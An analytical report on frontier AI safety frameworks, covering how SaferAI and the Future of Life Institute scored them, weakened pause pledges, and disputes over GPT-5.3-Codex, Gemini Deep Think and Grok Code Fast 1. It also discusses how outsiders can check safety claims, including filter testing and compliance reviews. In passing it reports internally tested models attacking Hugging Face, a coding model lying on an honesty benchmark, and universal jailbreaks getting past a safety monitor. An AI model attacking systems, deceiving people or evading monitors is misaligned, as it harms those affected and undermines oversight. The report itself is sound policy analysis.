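In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

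Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | What a company should set out | Median | Highest score | Score for copying the best on every criterion |
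|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which known risks it covers, how it will look for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which thresholds keep it within that limit | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Its safeguards, the evidence that they work, and how it will monitor them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
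| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the public learns | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Governance has the most room for easy improvement. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could create the same roles now. In risk analysis, a company that copied every leader's practices would still score only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has a good method yet.

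All twelve companies scored low on some items. Nine scored 0% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. No company reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance, or scored above 10% on setting numerical standards for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

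SaferAI gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI the top score, 50%, for commitments to halt development. That seems generous to xAI, which said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people could score some passages differently, and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers can disagree with particular ones.

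The study scores documents, not conduct, so a careful company will score badly if it publishes little, and one that promises a lot will score well even if it does little. The scores also don't show whether a threshold is in the wrong place. The study uses a standard that Campos and colleagues adapted from other industries, and three of those researchers also co-wrote the study. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Several frameworks have changed since the study. The 34% is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

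I therefore wouldn't read much into 34% as an absolute mark. The 54% is harder to dismiss, because at least one company has already put each of those practices in writing. But 16 of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot without having to act on it.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, gave each company a letter grade in each domain, using their own weights. The institute averaged the grades and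 kept the individual ones confidential.

Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute urges all four to publish a full framework. It says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China, so the grades cover more than the text of a framework.

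The main complaint is that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute wants OpenAI's leaders to lose their power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

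A reader can trace each of SaferAI's scores to a quotation, but those scores leave out everything a company does outside its framework. The institute's panel could consider a wider range of evidence, but nobody outside the panel can reconstruct its grades. The two scales also can't be converted into each other. Because no AI company is close to SaferAI's standard for 100%, a 34% from SaferAI isn't necessarily worse than a B- from the institute.

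The two assessments rank the companies in the same order, apart from a near tie between Google DeepMind and Meta, and find the same gaps. This agreement is reassuring, but the assessments are not fully independent, since the institute divides this domain under the same four headings as SaferAI.

### What would break the promise?

A simple way to test a commitment is to ask what the company would have to do to break it.

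| Commitment | Company and version | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| To "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Continuing without having specified them, though OpenAI judges whether they are adequate |
| That it "may" shut down a system | xAI (August 2025) | Nothing |
| To keep to the safeguards in its latest Risk Report, or else track and report noteworthy changes | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Making a noteworthy change without reporting it |
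| To achieve the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Nothing, because these are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic must report whether it met them |

xAI shows how much one word can matter. In its draft of February 2025, it committed to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August this had become "we may notify". A commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards also disappeared. "As appropriate" is slightly firmer than "may", because someone at least has to make a judgement, but that someone works for the company.

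Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards will work on future models, and a detailed promise might oblige a company to do something useless. That is a reason to leave the method open, but a company could do so and still promise not to release a model until some method works.

Other promises depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model could fall below it if a rival had already released something equally capable. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors, and OpenAI can relax its safeguards under the conditions described earlier. Even under its old policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

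Such clauses are a problem because small increases in risk add up. As a hypothetical example, if ten companies in turn each released a model that raised the existing risk by 10%, each could say that it had made little difference, even though together they would have multiplied the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. According to SaferAI, however, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards.

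Competitors' conduct can also raise standards. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model for this.

Finally, a company can change the promise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small, and it logs and explains them. SaferAI found no explanation for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or just wants an easier rule. A notice period would prevent a company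 from relaxing a requirement in the week it was about to miss it.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic has amended the new policy four times, and it still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

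| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 and its amendments |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model. | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors, but remains free to pause in others. |
| Safeguards for future models | Each capability threshold has required safeguards. | Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should be able to show, and lists its own plans separately. |
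| Goals | No equivalent roadmap. | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, and Anthropic reports whether it met them. |
| Risk analysis | Internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries. | Public Risk Reports every three to six months. |
| Outside review | A yearly check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures. | The yearly check continues. Outside experts must also review some Risk Reports, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request more reviews. |

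Anthropic still makes some firm promises, including to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also now addresses one of the items on which every company scored 0%, by letting reviewers of its Risk Reports publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they keep confidential information secret. If SaferAI scored the new policy, Anthropic would probably gain marks on that item and lose them on halting development.

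The Roadmap has had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October, almost three months early, by building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. These projects are useful, but Anthropic chooses goals it thinks it can reach, and missing one doesn't prevent it from going ahead with a model.

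### The Frontier Compliance Framework

In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the view of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She writes that the framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces a vague document, while Anthropic's detailed promises are in the voluntary one.

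If she is right, Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause two months later without changing anything that California could enforce.

Gallagher thinks Anthropic responded to the law by minimising its commitments. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents because its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while laws like SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework. Both explanations for Anthropic's approach could be true. A law that penalises companies for breaking their own published promises gives them a reason to limit those promises.

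### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's revision got the most attention, partly because the company explained it at length. The other companies also loosened some commitments while adding to other parts of their frameworks.

| Company | What became weaker | What became stronger or broader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version (December 2023) to version 2 (April 2025) | It dropped a dedicated programme for finding new categories of risk and added the clause on competitors. | It added Safeguards Reports. |
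| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) to 3.0 (September 2025) | It made several thresholds less precise, added the comparison with competitors, and stopped naming the councils that review safety cases. | It added harmful manipulation, and extended its coverage of misalignment and internal use. |
| Meta, 2025 to mid-2026 | The Future of Life Institute includes it among the four companies that weakened or abandoned pause pledges. | It gave more detail on identifying risks and modelling threats, and added provisions on loss of control. |

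Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research became less precise between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 referred to substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024, which an outsider could have tried to check against data. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", without specifying which years to use or how much acceleration would meet the threshold.

SaferAI judged that Meta's 2025 framework made the clearest commitment of the three to stop development if safeguards failed. But the "uniquely enable" condition meant that the commitment would rarely apply to a company behind its rivals.

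### Should a company promise to pause alone?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has given one of the main reasons for abandoning the pause commitment. Gallagher reports him saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. But Anthropic's own employees decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that it had could have forced a ruinous slowdown on the company.

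This argument is serious because the findings had become so subjective, as Anthropic admitted when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6. If the evidence is ambiguous and one answer is extremely expensive for the company, even honest staff may lean towards the other. Removing the penalty makes it easier for a company to admit that its model is dangerous, and the public might gain more from that admission than from a pause rule that the company never triggers.

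Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone may leave the world in more danger, because the risk to society depends on every developer. If the careful developers stop and the others don't, the least careful set the pace. The careful ones also lose the advanced models they need for safety research, and probably some influence over policy.

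Critics reply that a pause commitment matters only when keeping it would hurt the company's business. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate anything that cut their returns. Anthropic's own text supports this criticism. The company says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the commitment before it had required a long pause.

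The critics also have an answer to Karnofsky. If the staff who assess a model are under too much pressure, the company could keep the penalty but let outsiders make the decision. Companies would find this hard to accept, but it would address the problem he describes.

The two sides disagree less about competition than they appear to. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is roughly Kaplan's point. She wants an outside body to write minimum standards for everyone, as an independent board does for American accounting. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also calls for legislation covering the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants development to slow down.

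By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But no company has offered to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if several companies in several countries stop at once, on identical and verifiable terms.

### The first test of the new policy

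The situation Anthropic's new policy was written for arose in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for automated research. The filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, bases this finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

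This seems to support Karnofsky. Nine months after removing the automatic penalty, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, based on a forecast and without waiting for proof from a current model. But the announcement was in a prospectus, and a company that sells shares to the public has strong legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the new policy may have had little to do with it.

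Crossing the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop, but on 30 November the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

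*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit well with the prediction that investors would punish any delay. It also slightly weakens Kaplan's argument, at least for short delays. Delaying a release by six weeks costs some revenue, but research inside the company can continue, so it costs far less than halting development.

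Anthropic could have committed to such a delay in its policy beforehand. For example, it could have promised to hold back its next model for at least six weeks after crossing the threshold, whatever its competitors were doing. The burden would have been limited and known in advance, and anyone could have checked the dates to see whether the company kept its word.

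## Do companies do what their policies say?

Most existing promises are harder to check than a fixed six-week delay. The most systematic attempt to check such promises covers the voluntary commitments that companies began making at the White House in July 2023.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by 31 December 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by that date. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

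The companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| What the companies promised | Companies with adequate public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| To report what their models can do | 16 |
| To report inappropriate uses of their models | 15 |
| To share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| To test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| To share safety information with governments | 2 |
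| To empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| To have a programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |
| To support efforts that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some of the companies also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, so a company can evidently disclose something about it.

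Some of the high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but eight of them didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

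The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, and most of the frameworks in METR's comparison came out after the study's cut-off. One simple test of the later Seoul commitments is whether each company published a framework, and eight of the twenty had not by late 2025. It is harder to tell whether the other twelve follow theirs, and the best evidence comes from disputes over particular models.

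### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity. There is a dispute over whether the model needed the safeguards against misalignment that version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires for "large-scale internal deployment" at that level.

The framework's table lists each threshold's risk and safeguards in separate columns. According to the risk column, a model with strong hacking skills could get past OpenAI's own controls if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

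OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls this wording "ambiguous". It says OpenAI meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy. The card also acknowledges that OpenAI did not monitor internal use in real time, and that its monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. So if the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably hadn't met it.

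The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that indirect tests and expert judgements, including those of its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

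The critics' reading fits the text better. Another part of the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with a High rating in any category also has long-range autonomy, so under OpenAI's reading the separate rule for cybersecurity would add very little. At least one outsider also read the rule the critics' way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualifies this with "probably", which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

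Even on OpenAI's reading, the model may have needed the safeguards. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and the evidence in its system card is mixed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

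OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but it did not assume the model was autonomous, even though it had no good way to rule that out either. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the misalignment safeguards.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when the allegation came out. The rule covers only large-scale internal use, but the system card doesn't give the number of employees who were using the model. The disputed safeguards addressed a real danger, since models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face five months later.

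### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models explore several lines of reasoning at once. In the then current version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promised a further risk assessment whenever a new version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

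The updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A fairer comparison is with the first version of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% according to *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025). By that comparison, the score still nearly doubled in ten weeks. Puzzles are a poor measure of danger, but the clause refers to any material increase in performance.

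When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. These replies come only from Gallagher's account.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now uses that name for the February version. This supports the Midas Project's suspicion that users had been using an unannounced new model for a week. Google could reply that the safety report describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but that is a weak reason to rely on the older model's evaluations.

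Google reported that the new model was below the critical level in all five areas it tested. On research engineering tasks, the model scored 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed below the alert threshold, which serves as an early warning. So the update may well have been safe to release even if Google broke its own rule.

Google could also defend not testing every update by pointing to its alert thresholds. It sets them low enough that if a model is below them, it can assume no model will reach the critical level before the next scheduled tests. That argument would be reasonable, but it didn't cover cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold.

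The main unanswered question is when Google tested the new model, because the safety report doesn't give dates. If Google finished testing before 12 February, it probably kept its promise but published the results a week late. If it tested the model afterwards, people were using a substantially better model before Google had fully assessed it. The clause doesn't specify whether Google must assess an updated version before releasing it, or whether it must publish the result.

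Google has since adopted a more formal way to decide whether to reassess a model. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, introduces "material capability change assessments", which help to decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful abilities. These assessments should make it harder to overlook whether a model needs reassessing.

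### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's policy of August 2025 contained a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%.

Drew concludes from company documents that xAI violated its safety policy by releasing a coding model (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, The Information, September 2025). Gallagher reports that xAI said the policy's limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

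xAI's argument isn't absurd, since people don't usually ask a coding model for its views. But they do rely on it to tell them whether its code works and what it has changed on their computers. Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a bigger risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do. xAI's defence would be much stronger if the policy had exempted coding models before the release. She mentions no such exemption, and without one this is the clearest breach of the three.

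The dispute also shows the advantage of a numerical limit. 71.9% is clearly more than 50%, so the only issue is which models the limit covers. If xAI had promised "appropriate" honesty, it would have been much harder to accuse it of breaking its policy. This gives companies a bad incentive to write vague policies, since they are less likely to get caught breaking them.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she presumably means the share of lies. A result this close to the limit isn't very informative. If the test had 1,000 questions, for example, chance alone could move the score by about three percentage points in either direction.

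### When a policy changed a decision

Some companies have also added safeguards or delayed work because of their policies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's first release under its High safeguards for biology was ChatGPT Agent, in July 2025.

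GPT-5.3-Codex also belongs on this list. Because the model was rated High, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check prompts and answers for dangerous hacking help, tracked suspicious accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier features to verify their identity. These safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, whereas the Midas Project's complaint was about misalignment.

The safeguards had known weaknesses. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks that each worked on all six dangerous test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks were difficult to find and that its other safeguards could catch the people who used them. The policy clearly led OpenAI to build safeguards, but OpenAI decided how good they had to be.

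The strongest case of a company following its policy is OpenAI's handling of its Astra model. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that the model might be Critical, OpenAI reported that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. By September, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

The framework was only one reason for these delays. In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. In September, it attributed the two-week pause in training mainly to the attack, so it might have paused without any framework. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did. OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in the attack, and it began monitoring all use of the model with tools specifically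 because of the possible Critical rating.

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview and its six-week delay in November are weaker evidence of compliance because its policy required neither. The policy may still have influenced the delay.

These examples don't show how often companies comply, because companies publicize their own caution and watchdog groups look for lapses. Outsiders may also miss some effects of a policy, such as a team abandoning a risky product because it expects the safety review to go badly. They may miss some breaches too, particularly those involving models that a company uses only internally.

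### Why the disputes are hard to settle

Ambiguous commitments are hard to assess even for people with no stake in the result. In the White House study, two researchers scored every company independently and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or about a quarter. Wang and colleagues cite the commitments' ambiguity as a core reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise found that vague commitments make it difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept". A company interpreting its own policy just before a launch has the same difficulty, and it also has a financial interest in the answer.

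There is also no agreed judge of whether a company has followed its policy. OpenAI, Google and xAI each decided what their own rules required, and critics could object only after the release. Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI in July whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had met the Critical standard, and OpenAI did not answer. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had met it, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and called it the first model it was designating at that level, which implies that it had not given the earlier models that rating. Rating them Critical would have triggered the framework's rule on halting development.

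Late or missing reports make it harder to check a company's judgement in time to prevent harm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the report it had promised to governments, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025) in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher. A report published weeks after a release can still help researchers, but inadequate testing may already have caused harm by then.

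Companies could prevent some of these disputes fairly easily. Google could state in each safety report which version of a model it tested and when, which would probably settle the main question about Deep Think. OpenAI could correct an ambiguous rule in its framework before releasing a model that the rule might cover. In February, it instead used the safety report for the disputed model to explain what it had meant by the rule.

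## How can outsiders check a safety claim?

In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1, each company interpreted its own rule and held most of the evidence. How well outsiders can check a company's answer depends on what the company lets them see. For example, outsiders could examine the hypothetical claim "our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests" in five ways.

| Method | What the checker sees | What the result can establish about the filter |
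|---|---|---|
| Reading public documents | The safety policy, safety reports and other published material | Whether the claim is clear and fits what the company has said elsewhere |
| External testing before release | The model itself, usually through an API (a connection for sending it requests), for days or weeks | How often the filter blocks the testers' own requests |
| Review of the company's risk report | The company's argument, often with unpublished evidence and answers from staff | Whether the evidence supports the 99%, and whether 99% supports the company's conclusion about risk |
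| Compliance review | Internal records and staff | Whether the company tested, approved and ran the filter as its policy requires |
| Full audit | Models, security, computing hardware and decisions across the company | Whether the filter works and covers every route to the model, and whether thieves could avoid it by stealing the weights |

Anyone can use the first method. A careful reader would ask what counts as a harmful request, who wrote the test requests, and which version of the filter was tested. The Midas Project found most of its evidence in public documents, so this method can be quite effective for checking a specific promise. But a reader can't tell whether the 99% figure is true.

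### How many tests would it take?

An outside tester can send the model harmful requests and count how many get past the filter. If the filter blocks a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it blocks *n* independent requests in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99%, the tester needs the filter to block 299 requests in a row. A filter with a lower *p* would have less than a 5% chance of doing this, and 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

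Blocking all 50 requests in a test would support a claimed block rate of only about 94%. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 473 requests. Good filters can also fail the test by chance. A filter that blocks 99.5% of requests would block all 299 only about 22% of the time, so a single failure doesn't show that the company's claim is false.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the kind of requests the claim covers. If the tester rewords ten requests about thirty times each, the results may provide little more evidence than ten tests. Testers also can't draw at random from the requests that future attackers will send, because nobody has a list of them.

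Attackers who adapt are a bigger problem, because they see what gets through and change their approach. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, they can use it on every request, so a filter that blocks 99% of a tester's requests would block almost none of theirs. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a trick of this kind for GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers should therefore report the share of ordinary test requests that the filter blocked, and also how long skilled people took to get past it and what access they had.

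### Was the filter switched on?

A filter protects only the conversations that go through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it changed its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

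Testers who sent thousands of requests through Anthropic's public products could have measured the filter accurately and still missed this gap. METR reviewed only the February risk report's section on automated research, and it stated that it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A compliance reviewer could have asked for a list of every place where people used the models and checked it against the places where the filter ran. An auditor with access to the system's logs could also have checked whether that list was complete.

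*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this sort of mistake an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. The conclusion may be wrong because the company changed the filter's settings after the test, runs other models with weaker safeguards, or protects its public product well but its model weights badly.

### Compliance reviews

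*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer does not judge whether the framework is adequate. When the paper was written, Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews.

Having an outsider review whether a company follows its safety policy should have three main benefits. The company would probably comply more often, because employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. People outside the company, including competitors, would get independent evidence of whether it complies. This matters for competitors because some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. Directors and staff would also learn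 more about what other teams do.

An outside review requires fees and staff time and creates a risk of leaks. The reviewer may also wrongly pass a company, creating a false sense of security, or wrongly fail it, damaging its reputation. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or legal trouble, or would lose money if a launch were delayed. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements allow staff to say.

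A company that wants a review has to make six choices, and the paper describes three versions of the review. The "Big Four" accounting firms are KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| What they see | Sources such as public documents and organisation charts | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Evidence of daily practice and technical systems as well |
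| How they judge | They apply the framework as written. | They turn it into a short list of controls and check each one. | They do the same with a full list. |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, and a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, and detailed results to key stakeholders |
| What happens if it fails | It delays nothing. | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. |
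| When | Occasionally | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would add very little. A reviewer with an organisation chart could confirm that someone is in charge of the filter, but not that the filter was on, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. The pairing in the middle column makes more sense because Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on compliance work and low on frontier AI, and rate firms such as METR and Apollo Research high on frontier AI and low on compliance work.

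Turning a framework into a list of controls may be the most useful step. For example, "we filter dangerous requests" could become "the filter runs on every route to the model, and staff check this each week". A reviewer who had done this with OpenAI's framework would probably have noticed the ambiguous cybersecurity rule before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

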